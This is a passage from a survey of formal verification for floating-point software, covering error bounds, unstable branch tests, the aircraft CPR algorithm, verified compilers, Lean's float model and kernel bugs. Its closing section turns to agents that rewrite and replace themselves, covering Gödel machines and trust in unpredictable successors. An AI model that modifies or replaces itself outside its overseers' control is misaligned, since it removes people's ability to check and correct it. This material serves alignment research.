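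VCFloat2 assumes that its inputs are exact, which is a serious restriction when one routine passes a rounded result to another. Gappa and FPTaylor do not have this restriction.

*Numerical Fuzz* (Kellison and Hsu, 2024) presents a programming language designed around how errors pass between routines. A function's type includes its sensitivity, which is the largest factor by which it can magnify an error in its input, and a bound on the new rounding error it adds.

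They measure the distance between a computed value and the ideal value as |ln(ideal/computed)|, which is very close to the relative error when that is small. By this measure, squaring a number exactly doubles any error in it, because ln(x²) = 2 ln x. A function that squares its input and rounds the result therefore has sensitivity 2 and rounding error u. Applying it twice gives x⁴:

- The first call produces an error of at most u.
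- The second call doubles that to 2u and adds another u.
- The total is at most 3u, or about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision.

With ordinary relative error, the same calculation gives (1 + u)³ − 1 = 3u + 3u² + u³, and longer programs produce more of these extra terms. Measuring error with logarithms avoids them because the errors add. In 2025, Fan and colleagues proved the basic properties of the logarithmic measure in Rocq and connected it to the standard model of rounding.

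The type checker for Numerical Fuzz needs no search, and Kellison and Hsu report that it is often much faster than existing tools and produces competitive bounds. But its error measure works only if the ideal and computed values are nonzero and have the same sign. Subtraction has no finite sensitivity under this measure because of cancellation.

### Loops and branches

Kellison and Hsu note that most existing tools handle only small expressions and programs that run straight from top to bottom. A tool can write out a loop with a few passes as one long formula, but not a loop whose number of passes is unknown. Someone then has to supply an invariant that bounds the error after i passes. Rasheed and Konečný did this for a square-root program with up to five passes. They guessed from the number of operations that rounding would add at most a fixed amount of error per pass, and automatic provers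 confirmed the guess. Rasheed and Konečný postponed work on the loop that AdaCore's original sine function uses for inputs beyond 802.

The wave equation shows how hard it can be to find the right invariant. By 2026, AI systems were doing much of this work. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko et al., 2026) describes VSCL, a library of 1.7 million lines that AI agents wrote for the proof assistant Lean. It includes results from all 28 chapters of a standard textbook on numerical error. Its bound for matrix multiplication builds on a bound for dot products, which builds on a model of rounded addition. An AI agent also proved 60 statements from research papers, three times each with access to the library and three times each without, and Lean accepted all 360 proofs.

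VSCL's error bounds assume that nothing overflows or underflows, so anyone who applies them to a program must also prove that neither happens in it. Fountoulakis and colleagues plan to connect the bounds to actual machine arithmetic. *FloatLib* (2026), a Lean library of verified floating-point arithmetic, provides error bounds for user-defined formats.

A range condition is easily lost when a proof is formalised. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, the AI model Claude had to formalise a pen-and-paper proof that assumed no overflow or underflow. Claude's first version used an idealised number format with unlimited exponents, in which overflow is impossible. A theorem about that format would not need the range condition that a real machine requires.

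Fountoulakis and colleagues also showed why tests cannot replace an error bound. They examined the five best entries in a 2026 competition for fast matrix programs, whose organisers had invited people to use AI agents. All five had passed every accuracy test, but each failed on some new inputs from the same generator. The winner failed in 155 of 1,050 cases. An error bound covers every input that satisfies its assumptions.

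Branches cause a different difficulty. A dot product performs the same operations whatever the values of its inputs, so each rounded result has an ideal result to compare it with. But if a program tests whether a number is below zero, a small rounding error can make it take a different branch from the ideal calculation. A bound on each rounding error then no longer limits how far the program's result is from the ideal one.

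## What happens when a program compares rounded numbers?

Consider a three-line program in double precision:

1. x := 0.1 + 0.2
2. if x ≤ 0.3, return 0
3. otherwise, return 100

Over the reals, x equals 0.3 and the program returns 0. On the machine, the sum is 0.30000000000000004, one machine number above the one that represents 0.3, so the program returns 100. An error of about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ in x therefore causes an error of 100 in the result.

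A more accurate format narrows the region around the threshold where rounding can make the comparison wrong, but does not eliminate it. In single precision, the unit roundoff is about 500 million times larger than in double precision, but the rounded sum happens to equal the rounded 0.3, so the program returns the right answer.

The comparison in line 2 is an unstable test, meaning that its outcome on rounded numbers can differ from its outcome on the ideal ones. Suppose the machine takes a branch that computes f, while the ideal calculation takes a branch that computes g. Writing f̃ for the rounded version of f, the triangle inequality gives

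|f̃(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f̃(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)|

*Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz, 2020) divides the error into two terms, ordinary rounding error and the difference between the two branches. The second term does not depend on the number format.

Sometimes that difference is negligible. A program for the absolute value returns −x if x is below 0 and x otherwise. Near zero, rounding can change the result of the test, but the two branches differ by only 2|x|, so taking the wrong one causes only a small error. Serious errors occur where the function jumps from one value to another.

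### A floor function in air traffic control

The floor function, which rounds a number down to an integer, jumps at every integer. Compact Position Reporting (CPR), the algorithm that most commercial aircraft in the United States and Europe must use to encode their positions, depends heavily on this function. These aircraft broadcast their positions in messages with only 35 bits for latitude and longitude together. Sending each coordinate directly in 17 bits would give an accuracy worse than 300 metres, so the standard prescribes CPR, which is meant to achieve about 5 metres.

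CPR divides latitude into 60 zones of 6 degrees, about 360 nautical miles each, and divides each zone into 2¹⁷ bins. An aircraft sends the number of its bin but not its zone. The receiver works out the zone from a reference position known to be near the aircraft, or from a pair of messages, one of which uses 59 zones instead of 60. Longitude is encoded similarly.

If a number should be exactly 1 but the machine has 0.999999, the floor function returns 0 instead of 1, so an error of a millionth becomes an error of 1. An error of 1 in the zone number moves the aircraft's computed position by a whole zone. Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, give a case in which a standard single-precision implementation misplaces an aircraft by about 1,500 nautical miles.

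Pilots and manufacturers had in fact reported wrong positions. Titolo (2025), in *Taming floating-point rounding errors with proofs*, mentions one from Airservices Australia that was 241 nautical miles off. Rounding was an obvious suspect, but it was not the only fault. Dutle, Moscato and colleagues, in *A Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, used the proof assistant PVS to show that the published requirements were insufficient even with exact real arithmetic. The standard allowed any reference position within half a zone of the aircraft, which is 3 degrees of latitude. Their counterexample runs as follows:

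- The aircraft is at latitude 5.99999997765 and the reference position is at 2.99999998882, slightly less than 3 degrees away.
- The nearest bin centre is at 6 degrees. That is bin 0 of the next zone, so the aircraft sends 0.
- There is a bin 0 at 0 degrees and another at 6 degrees. The reference position is slightly closer to the one at 0, so the receiver places the aircraft on the equator.

The specification itself was wrong, so no number format could have prevented the failure. Dutle and colleagues reduced the permitted distance by half a bin and proved that decoding then works over the reals.

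That left the rounding. Titolo and colleagues rewrote the formulas so that, wherever possible, no rounding happens before a floor. Their version takes each coordinate as a 32-bit integer a, which represents 360a/2³² degrees. For a northern latitude and z zones, it computes

t = a × z + 2¹⁴

bin = ⌊t × 2⁻¹⁵⌋ − 2¹⁷ × ⌊t × 2⁻³²⌋

Here a is at most 2³⁰ and z is at most 60, so t is an integer below 2³⁶, and double precision represents it exactly. Multiplying by a power of two is also exact, so both floors receive exact arguments and the program always returns the ideal bin number. For the aircraft in the counterexample, a is 71,582,788 and t is 4,294,983,664, so the bin is 131,072 − 131,072 = 0.

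Decoding cannot be entirely exact, because the size of a zone may be a number such as 360/59. Titolo and colleagues therefore proved that the decoded coordinate is within 2.2888 × 10⁻⁵ degrees, or half a bin, of the ideal one.

The proof in *Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, by Dutle, Moscato and colleagues, has two parts, called real conformance and software conformance. The first part is a PVS proof that the new formulas equal the old ones over the reals. The second compares the C program with the new formulas, using the code analyser Frama-C together with Gappa and another automatic prover. The team used the same method to verify a second version that uses only 32-bit unsigned integers. According to NASA's *Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, the verified C programs became the reference implementations in the international standard.

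### A warning as a third answer

Few programs can make all their tests exact. Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs*, transform a program so that it returns a warning when it cannot be sure which branch is right. Suppose an analysis has proved that the computed value e is within ε of the ideal one. The test "e > 0" then becomes:

- If e > ε, take the first branch. The ideal value must be positive.
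- If e ≤ −ε, take the second branch. The ideal value cannot be positive.
- Otherwise, return a warning.

One example chooses a turning direction for aircraft on course to come too close. It computes e = s₁v₂ − s₂v₁ from positions and velocities, and returns 1 if e is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. For inputs between −100 and 100, a NASA tool called PRECiSA proves that the computed e differs from its ideal value by at most ε, which is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹². The transformed program never returns 0, because doing so is safe only if the ideal value is exactly zero, and a computed value with an error of up to ε cannot establish that.

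Titolo and colleagues proved two properties of the transformation in PVS. If the transformed program returns anything other than a warning, the original program returns the same result, and the machine and ideal calculations take the same branch on that input. Whenever the two calculations would take different branches, the transformed program returns a warning. The error therefore includes only the rounding term, not the difference between the branches.

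The method produces false warnings because ε covers the worst-case error, and most actual errors are smaller. Titolo and colleagues tried it on a geofencing program, which checks whether a drone is inside a permitted polygon. For random points in the surrounding square, the original and transformed programs agreed. For points very close to an edge, the transformed program always returned a warning, and the share of false warnings approached half as the distance shrank.

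A warning is also an outcome that the original specification does not mention. Like the concession in a retrenchment, it is useful only if the surrounding system can respond to it safely. The interval test of Miyamoto and Schwichtenberg does not return a third answer, but it requires a specification that allows either branch near the threshold. Such a specification is unlikely to be acceptable for a drone at the edge of an airport, because it would let the program report the drone as either inside or outside.

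The tool ReFlow now generates C code with these warnings directly from a specification over the reals, and the accompanying proofs are automatic. Titolo lists the geofencing program and NASA's detect-and-avoid software for drones among its applications. But the method needs the bound ε before the program runs, and such bounds are hard to obtain for loops with an unknown number of iterations.

### Numbers known to be too low or too high

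Kohlen and colleagues do without ε. Their extension of the Isabelle Refinement Framework lets a developer refine a real number to a machine number known to lie below it, or to one known to lie above it. For lower bounds, the coupling relation R_lb relates a machine number f to a real number r when

f ≤ r, f is not a NaN, and f ≥ 0.

So 2 can represent 3, but −2 cannot represent −1. The relation excludes negative numbers to keep multiplication safe, and it excludes NaN because a NaN is neither above nor below any number and so cannot be a bound. A mirror-image relation covers upper bounds.

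The most important operation in their program is the fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c and rounds only once. Recent Intel processors can perform it with rounding always down or always up. The lemma for lower bounds is that if the machine's three inputs are lower bounds of a, b and c, and the second input is positive and finite, then the rounded-down result is a lower bound of a × b + c. This holds because, with non-negative numbers, lowering an input cannot raise the exact result, and neither can rounding down.

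On a toy machine with two decimal places, let a = 1/3, b = 2/3 and c = 0.1. Their lower bounds are 0.33, 0.66 and 0.10. With these bounds, ab + c is exactly 0.3178, which rounds down to 0.31. The ideal value is about 0.3222.

The lemma needs the extra condition on b because zero times infinity is a NaN. In this application b is the probability of a transition, which is always positive. The lemma needs no range precondition against overflow. When a positive result is too large to represent, rounding down gives the largest finite number, which is still a lower bound, and rounding up gives infinity, which is a valid but useless upper bound.

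Comparisons need more care. Two lower bounds reveal nothing about the order of the numbers they represent, since either could be far too low. Kohlen and colleagues therefore test a ≤ b by comparing an upper bound of a with a lower bound of b. If the test succeeds, then

a ≤ upper bound of a ≤ lower bound of b ≤ b

and a really is at most b. If it fails, a may be larger, or the bounds may just be too loose. Take a = 2 and b = 5. With an upper bound of 3 for a and a lower bound of 4 for b, the machine answers yes. With 4 and 3 instead, it answers no, although 2 is still less than 5.

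The abstract specification therefore requires the test to return "no" when a > b and allows either answer otherwise. A "yes" guarantees that a ≤ b, but a "no" can mean either "false" or "unknown", which NASA's transformation distinguishes. The machine test is an ordinary refinement of the abstract one because the specification already permits this uncertainty.

Taking the minimum of two lower bounds works even though it requires comparing them. If the machine uses 4 as a lower bound for 5 and 3 as a lower bound for 6, it returns 3, which came from the larger real number, but 3 is still a lower bound for 5, the true minimum. As with the absolute value, the machine can take the wrong branch and still return a valid result.

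### Interval iteration

Kohlen and colleagues applied these rules to Markov decision processes, which model systems that involve both choice and chance. In each state an agent chooses an action, which leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A typical question is how likely the system is to reach a target state, such as "file transmitted", if the choices are as unfavourable as possible.

The usual algorithm, value iteration, improves an estimate until two successive estimates are close together. It can stop arbitrarily far from the true answer. Interval iteration instead keeps a lower and an upper bound for each state. The lower bounds start at 0, except for the target, which has 1. The upper bounds start at 1, except for a state from which the target is out of reach, which has 0. Each pass replaces the value v(s) of every other state with

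the minimum over all actions of p₁v(s₁) + p₂v(s₂) + …

where the action leads to s₁ with probability p₁, and so on. This update is monotone: larger values going in never give smaller values coming out. It also leaves the true probabilities unchanged. A set of values below the true probabilities therefore stays below them, and a set above them stays above.

Suppose a state has one action, which reaches the target with probability 0.5, fails permanently with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays in the same state. Each pass replaces v with 0.5 + 0.3v, and the true answer is 5/7, or about 0.7143. The table compares exact arithmetic with a machine that keeps two decimal places and rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

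| Pass | Exact lower | Exact upper | Rounded lower | Rounded upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.722 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.7085 | 0.7166 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.71255 | 0.71498 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.713765 | 0.714494 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The rounded bounds are correct on every line, but they stop changing after the fifth pass. If a user asked for a gap of 0.001, the program would never finish.

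Kohlen and colleagues proved that, over the reals, the gap closes if a preprocessing step first merges groups of states in which the agent could circulate indefinitely. If η is the smallest transition probability and every state is at most I levels from an end state, the gap after i × I passes is at most (1 − η^I)ⁱ. In the example, η is 0.2 and I is 1, so this bound falls below 10⁻⁶ after 62 passes. The actual gap is 0.3ⁱ, which falls below 10⁻⁶ after 12 passes.

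The verified program stops after L passes, or earlier if a flag is set. In the abstract version, the flag can take any value, because the bounds are correct after any number of passes. The concrete program sets the flag by checking whether the gap is below the user's threshold. Rounding can change the outcome of this check, but the result is correct either way.

The final theorem is a Hoare triple about the LLVM program. Its precondition is that the data in memory represent a well-formed, preprocessed model, and that the number of states fits in a 64-bit word with a little room to spare. Its postcondition is that, for every state s,

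computed lower bound of s ≤ true probability of s ≤ computed upper bound of s.

The triple does not guarantee that the bounds converge. With L = 0, the program returns its starting values, mostly 0 and 1, and still satisfies the triple. Once the program has finished, the user can take the distance between the two results as a bound on the error of either one.

Kohlen and colleagues tested whether the bounds come close in practice. They put the program into mcsta, with some unverified code to convert the probabilities, and ran it on 49 benchmark instances with 10⁶ to 10⁸ states. The threshold was 10⁻⁶ and the limit was ten million passes. They compared the program with two unverified implementations, one in C# with ordinary rounding and one in C with directed rounding.

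- Every instance reached the threshold before the limit on passes.
- Run times were comparable to those of both unverified versions, and no run reached the ten-minute timeout.
- The verified program used on average 20 percent more memory than the C# version and almost the same amount as the C version. The team suspects the way C# manages memory, since both of the other programs are native code called from C#.
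- The verified program and the C# version needed the same number of passes on every model but one, which its inventors had designed to converge very slowly.

These results are good evidence for models like the benchmarks. For a new model, the user has to look at the gap.

### When one-sided bounds are enough

The method suits algorithms with monotone operations and a lower and an upper bound that approach each other. Kohlen and colleagues expect it to work for other iterative algorithms that compute both bounds.

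Subtraction is harder, because increasing y decreases x − y. A lower bound on x − y requires a lower bound on x and an upper bound on y, so the program has to keep track of both bounds, and the gaps between them add up. In the vibrating-string program that Boldo and colleagues verified, the gap would more than double with every step, because directed rounding loses the cancellation their proof relied on.

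Jumps in functions such as floor also remain a problem. Floor is monotone, so taking the floor of a valid lower and upper bound gives valid bounds on the result. But if the ideal value is 1 and the computed bounds are 0.999999 and 1.000001, their floors are 0 and 1. Using more digits narrows the input bounds, but the floors can still differ by 1. A CPR receiver would then have to choose between two positions 360 nautical miles apart, both consistent with sound bounds.

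## What must hold below the program for the proof to count?

The interval-iteration theorem of Kohlen and colleagues is about an LLVM program, which a compiler must translate before a chip can execute it. Other software must supply the input. The compiler, the chip and this software are all part of the proof's trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes without proving. The proof assistant is also part of it, because a checked theorem is worth little if the checker also accepts false ones.

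### The compiler

A compiler can change a program's arithmetic without changing its formulas. *FloatLib* illustrates this with the fused multiply-add, which computes ax + b and rounds only once, at the end. In a format with 16 significant bits, let a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1, so that ax is exactly 1 − 2⁻¹⁸. Machine numbers just below 1 are 2⁻¹⁶ apart, so a separate multiplication rounds the product to 1, and adding b gives 0. The fused operation returns −2⁻¹⁸, the exact answer. A compiler that substitutes the fused operation improves the result here, but a proof about the two separate operations no longer applies to the machine code.

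Extra precision causes similar trouble. AdaCore's *Semantics of Floating Point Operations* warns that some intermediate calculations on x86 processors may use an extended format by default. That format has 64 significant bits instead of 53. A program in Cuoq's *On the precise analysis of C programs for FLT_EVAL_METHOD==2* (2013) tests whether 0.1 equals 1.0 divided by a variable that holds 10. The test succeeds if both sides have the same precision, because each is then the machine number nearest to 1/10. It fails if the compiler rounds the constant to 53 bits but keeps the quotient at 64.

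The extra bits don't always make the final result more accurate. *Innocuous Double Rounding of Basic Arithmetic Operations* explains double rounding with the example of 1.495, which rounds directly to 1 but rounds to 2 if it is first rounded to three digits, giving 1.50. Double rounding in binary can break the standard model. In double precision, 1 + (2⁻⁵³ + 2⁻⁸⁰) should round up to 1 + 2⁻⁵². An extended register first rounds the sum to 1 + 2⁻⁵³, an exact tie, which the tie rule then rounds down to 1. The relative error is slightly more than u, the model's bound.

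Such discrepancies can matter, though many people expect them to be negligible. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* presents a code fragment, based on real industrial code, in which they cause rare run-time errors that are extremely hard to diagnose.

Programmers can also let the compiler change the arithmetic. The "fast-math" flags of GCC and LLVM allow it to treat machine numbers like real numbers. It may then replace x × (x × (x × x)) with (x × x) × (x × x), which needs one fewer multiplication. It may also assume that no NaN occurs and delete the code that handles NaNs.

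### Two verified compilers

CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, rules such changes out. *Verified compilation of floating-point computations* (Boldo, Jourdan and colleagues, 2015) defines the floating-point arithmetic of CompCert's source language and target processors, and proves that compilation preserves a program's meaning. On x86, CompCert uses the SSE2 instructions, which have no extended format. An error bound proved for the C program therefore also holds for the machine code, provided the definition of the processor is accurate. VST, the library behind the verified square root, uses CompCert's definition of C, so its theorems can also be carried down to machine code. Kohlen and colleagues compile their program with the ordinary LLVM compiler, so they have to trust that LLVM compiles it correctly.

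The price of CompCert's approach is that it forbids fast-math optimisations altogether. Becker, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML*, allow them within a tolerance. CakeML is a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, and their extension, RealCake, lets the programmer mark the parts of a program that it may optimise. The proof has three parts:

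1. Every rewriting rule is an identity over the reals, so the optimised formula has the same ideal value as the original.
2. A verified checker called FloVer confirms a bound on the rounding error of the optimised formula.
3. CakeML's own correctness theorem carries the result down to machine code.

Their main example is jetEngine, a control formula that Appel and Kellison also used to compare tools. For x₁ between 0 and 5 and x₂ between −20 and 5, the machine code prints a number within 2⁻⁵ of the original formula's real-number value. Becker and colleagues call this relation error refinement. It is a tolerant specification that relates the real-valued formula to the printed output, with the usual exception that the program may run out of memory. It covers only formulas without loops or branches, because the underlying error analysis has the same limit.

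The fast-math optimisations made programs 3 percent faster on average across 51 test formulas, and 16 percent faster at best. A separate optimisation, which moves constants out of the formulas and leaves the arithmetic unchanged, gave an 83 percent speedup. On this evidence, strict arithmetic slows programs only slightly, at least in CakeML.

### Rounding modes and library functions

Both compilers end at a formal model of the processor, which has settings that a program can change, including the rounding mode. SPARK's proofs assume rounding to nearest with ties to even, so they no longer apply if a library changes the mode and doesn't restore it. Kohlen and colleagues avoid part of this risk because the AVX512 instructions they use specify the rounding direction.

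Some processors can also replace subnormal results with zero to save time. *FloatLib* notes that subtracting nearby machine numbers is then no longer always exact. For example, the machine computes 1.5 × 2⁻¹⁰²² − 2⁻¹⁰²² as 0. A program that checks x ≠ y before dividing by x − y can therefore still divide by zero.

IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for basic arithmetic and square roots, but only recommends it for functions such as sine and exponential. Two math libraries can therefore return different values for sin x, so a proof needs either an error bound for the library or a verified routine in its place.

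Correct rounding is hard for these functions because the program must determine which side of a rounding threshold the exact value is on. For posits, an alternative number format, *FloatLib* computes narrower and narrower intervals around exp(q) until one excludes the threshold. The search always ends because exp(q) is irrational for every rational q except 0, and the threshold is rational. The library's fast exponential for ordinary binary formats has no such guarantee.

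### Machine numbers inside Lean

A proof assistant also needs a definition of machine numbers before it can prove anything about them. Lean's built-in floats used to be opaque, so its kernel could not calculate with them. Without extra axioms, nobody could prove even that 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3. Lean 4.33 (2026), released in August, defines these floats through a logical model of their bits, and the kernel can now prove that inequality by calculation. Some operations remain opaque, according to Lean's reference manual. Compiled programs still use the processor's own instructions, so proofs about them assume that the processor matches the model. Tests support this assumption.

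The model has two easily confused kinds of equality. The theorem x = y compares bit patterns, so Lean can prove that a NaN equals itself and that 0 differs from −0. The comparison a program executes follows IEEE 754 and gives the opposite answer in both cases.

Three projects from 2026 deal with different parts of this gap. *FloatLib* does its verified arithmetic in software instead of relying on the chip's floating-point unit. For 8-bit formats it can look up the result of an addition in a table of 2¹⁶ entries, and for larger formats it uses optimised integer routines. Each routine comes with a proof that it returns exactly what a simple reference definition returns for every input, including NaNs and signed zeros. The library chooses a routine by estimated speed, so a bad estimate only makes the computation slower.

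Separate theorems connect the reference definition to the reals, and they apply only when the result is finite. The library maps infinities and NaNs to 0 when it translates them into real numbers, so without that condition an overflowing sum would count as zero. Execution still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and on the processor's integer instructions. It is also slow, taking about 139 nanoseconds for a single-precision addition, compared with 23 in an established unverified software library.

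The standard itself can also be wrong. In *FLoPS*, Chang, Park and Lim (2026) formalised P3109, a draft IEEE standard for machine-learning formats with as few as three bits in total and one bit of precision. They proved that three descriptions of each format agree: the bit patterns, an algebraic definition and the set of values. The work exposed several errors in the draft, which the working group has since fixed.

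Facts that hold in larger formats can fail in formats this small. With one bit of precision, every positive machine number is a power of two. The number 3 then lies halfway between 2 and 4, and the usual rule of rounding ties to the even significand doesn't work because neither significand is even, so P3109 uses the exponents instead. Chang and colleagues also found that a known property of ExtractScalar, an algorithm that splits a number into two parts, fails at this precision.

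They also prove a more encouraging result about FastTwoSum, a short algorithm that recovers the rounding error of an addition. P3109 allows an overflowing sum to be replaced by the largest finite number, and FastTwoSum then recovers the overflow error exactly. For example, if the largest finite number is 240, the machine computes 240 + 20 as 240, and FastTwoSum returns the missing 20.

The third project, *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), applies Lean to neural networks. It gives the same network several meanings: one over exact reals, one that rounds each real result to single precision, and one that computes with the bits of a single-precision number. It proves that the bit-level result equals the rounded-real result for basic arithmetic, as long as no overflow, infinity or NaN occurs during the computation.

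The proofs do not cover the fast programs that run networks on graphics processors. TorchLean explicitly assumes that these programs agree with the formal model on details such as rounding mode and order of addition. Avoiding that assumption is much slower. One step in the design of a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with the bit-level model. Even TorchLean's checker for a set of image-recognition problems uses Lean's fast built-in floats, so it also depends on the processor's arithmetic.

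### Bugs in the proof checker

Even a small kernel can contain mistakes. In September 2026, version 4.34 of Lean removed three ways to prove "False", from which every other statement follows. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them after using the company's internal models.

One of the three was an integer overflow, a kind of range error that Lean is used to rule out in other programs. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a specially built input could make the count wrap around. The runtime then released memory that was still in use, and an attacker could use this to produce a false proof.

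All three bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly when a proof comes from an untrusted source. A second checker written by other programmers sometimes helps. One such checker, nanoda, caught the attacks based on one bug but accepted the false proof based on another. Lean now also requires a recent version of GMP, a library for large integers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results unsound.

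### The code around the program

The tool mcsta, which runs Kohlen and colleagues' program, stores each probability as a fraction of two 64-bit integers. Unverified code converts the numerator and denominator to double-precision numbers, then divides them twice, rounding down for the lower bound and up for the upper bound. These bounds are valid if both integers are at most 2⁵³, because the conversion is then exact.

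Above that limit, the first conversion can make the bounds wrong. For the probability (2⁵³ + 3)/2⁵⁴, rounding to nearest changes the numerator to 2⁵³ + 4. The division is then exact, so both bounds equal 1/2 + 2⁻⁵². The true probability is 1/2 + 0.75 × 2⁻⁵², which is below the lower bound. Such fractions are presumably rare and the error is tiny, but the input would violate the theorem's precondition.

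The formal guarantee would also no longer hold if mcsta's parser produced a malformed model, such as one with a state that has no actions. George and colleagues describe the same risk for neural networks. Developers often verify an exported copy of a network, but the copy may handle padding or masking differently from the original, in which case the certificate doesn't apply to the network in use.

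### The chip

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced wrong results in a calculation about prime numbers to Intel's Pentium processor. The chip's division circuit used a lookup table to choose each digit of the quotient, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. It computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than 500 billion times the unit roundoff of double precision. Intel estimated that the error affected one random division in nine billion, which is why ordinary testing had missed it. The company took a $475 million charge to cover replacements.

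Multiplying the wrong quotient by 3,145,727 would have exposed the error, because the product is 256 less than 4,195,835. *FloatLib* includes a check of this kind in one of its division routines. The routine accepts a proposed quotient q and remainder r only if qd + r equals the scaled numerator and r is smaller than the divisor d. Otherwise, it switches to a slower method with its own proof.

Intel expanded its use of formal verification after the Pentium error. John Harrison used HOL Light, which he created, to verify algorithms for Intel's Itanium processor. Itanium had no complete division instruction, so software refined an approximate reciprocal with a series of fused multiply-adds. Harrison proved that the final quotient is correctly rounded, including in cases so close to a tie that random tests would almost never find them. These proofs assume that the fused multiply-add circuit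 works correctly. Engineers verify circuits too, but outsiders cannot inspect the proofs because the designs are proprietary, as Geoffrey Irving remarked in a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023).

A proof about a circuit applies to an ideal chip. In a real one, a cosmic-ray particle can flip a stored bit, and a worn or defective transistor can occasionally produce a wrong result. Flipping the lowest bit of the double-precision number 1 changes it by 2⁻⁵², which an error bound with some slack might absorb, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into infinity. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, and running a calculation on two chips catches most other random faults. Neither excludes such faults completely, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. Duplication also doesn't protect against a design error that both copies share, which is why Ariane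 501's identical backup unit failed too.

### All the conditions together

| Side condition | Who can discharge it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The developer, by a proof or a run-time check; the customer must accept any new limit on inputs | The program stops, wraps around or continues with an infinity |
| Absence of NaN | The developer, by proving that no operation receives invalid inputs | Almost every later result is NaN, and comparisons can select the wrong branch |
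| Error tolerance | The customer sets it; the developer proves a bound below it | The result looks normal but is too inaccurate to use |
| Stable tests | The developer, through exact arithmetic or warnings; the customer, by allowing either branch near the threshold | A tiny rounding error can cause a large jump in the result |
| Termination or convergence | The developer, by a proof about the machine version or a limit on the number of passes | The program runs forever or returns bounds too wide to be useful |
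| Memory | The developer bounds the need; the operator provides enough | The program stops early, which many of the theorems permit |
| Compiler and runtime settings | The compiler's developers, by a correctness proof; the user, by choosing safe flags and the right rounding mode | The machine code computes something else, and the proved error bound may be false |
| Hardware | The manufacturer, by verifying the design; the operator, by using error correction and duplicate runs | The result can be wrong by any amount, often without warning |
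| Input accuracy | Whoever supplies the data or writes the conversion code | The program correctly solves the wrong problem |
| Proof checker | Its developers, by fixing bugs; the user, by running a second checker | Any of the proofs above may be worthless |

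## What changes when the program being proved correct is the agent's successor?

So far, people have been responsible for these conditions. An agent that writes its own successor takes over much of that work. In most theoretical models, the agent may replace itself only after proving that the replacement meets a stated criterion. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a similar rule for self-modifying programs in general.

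### The Gödel machine

The best-known version of the rule comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine runs a program p with two parts. One part acts in the world by any ordinary method, and the other searches for proofs. The search produces candidate programs, each called a switchprog, together with attempted proofs about them. It stops when it has proved the target theorem

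u(run switchprog now) > u(keep running p)

where u is the utility, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The machine then runs switchprog, which may rewrite all of p, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side already counts any better program that p might find later, so the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a switch globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent.

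The axioms describe the rewards, the environment, the initial program and the hardware. Schmidhuber's example of a hardware axiom concerns the instruction pointer of a 64-bit machine, the stored number that determines which instruction comes next. Slightly simplified, it is:

If the pointer holds n at time t, where 0 < n < 2⁶⁴ − 1, and no jump is due, then it holds n + 1 at time t + 1.

The range precondition is part of the axiom, so the axiom doesn't apply to a pointer that has reached 2⁶⁴ − 1. A proof about a successor must either show that the pointer stays below that value or use another axiom that covers overflow. The proofs are about the finite machine from the start, so they don't need the step from unbounded integers to machine words that Bentley's proof of binary search left out.

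The utility function u is still real-valued, but the machine doesn't have to calculate it. The machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, and a proof is a finite string of symbols even when it is about real numbers. For example, Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort of the rewrite, whatever the exact utility is.

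The hardware axioms describe an ideal chip. Schmidhuber acknowledges that any physical chip makes errors, and suggests a probabilistic version of the machine in which each theorem is true only with some stated probability. The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove to be one. Schmidhuber does not consider this a serious drawback, because humans could not do much without a proof either.

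### Trusting a successor without predicting it

An agent gains most from a successor that makes better decisions than it does, but it can't know those decisions in advance. If it could predict them in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection means reasoning about such a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

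*Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to expect it to choose moves aimed at winning.

In a formal proof, the successor's actions therefore appear only inside general statements. The agent proves "for every action a, if my successor takes a, then a is acceptable" without knowing which action the successor will take.

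A finite machine could in principle avoid this. If the successor chooses its action from a single 64-bit input, the agent could run it on all 2⁶⁴ inputs and check every result. At a billion inputs per second, that would take about 585 years. The agent could then look up every action in a table of the results and would not need the successor.

### The Löbian obstacle

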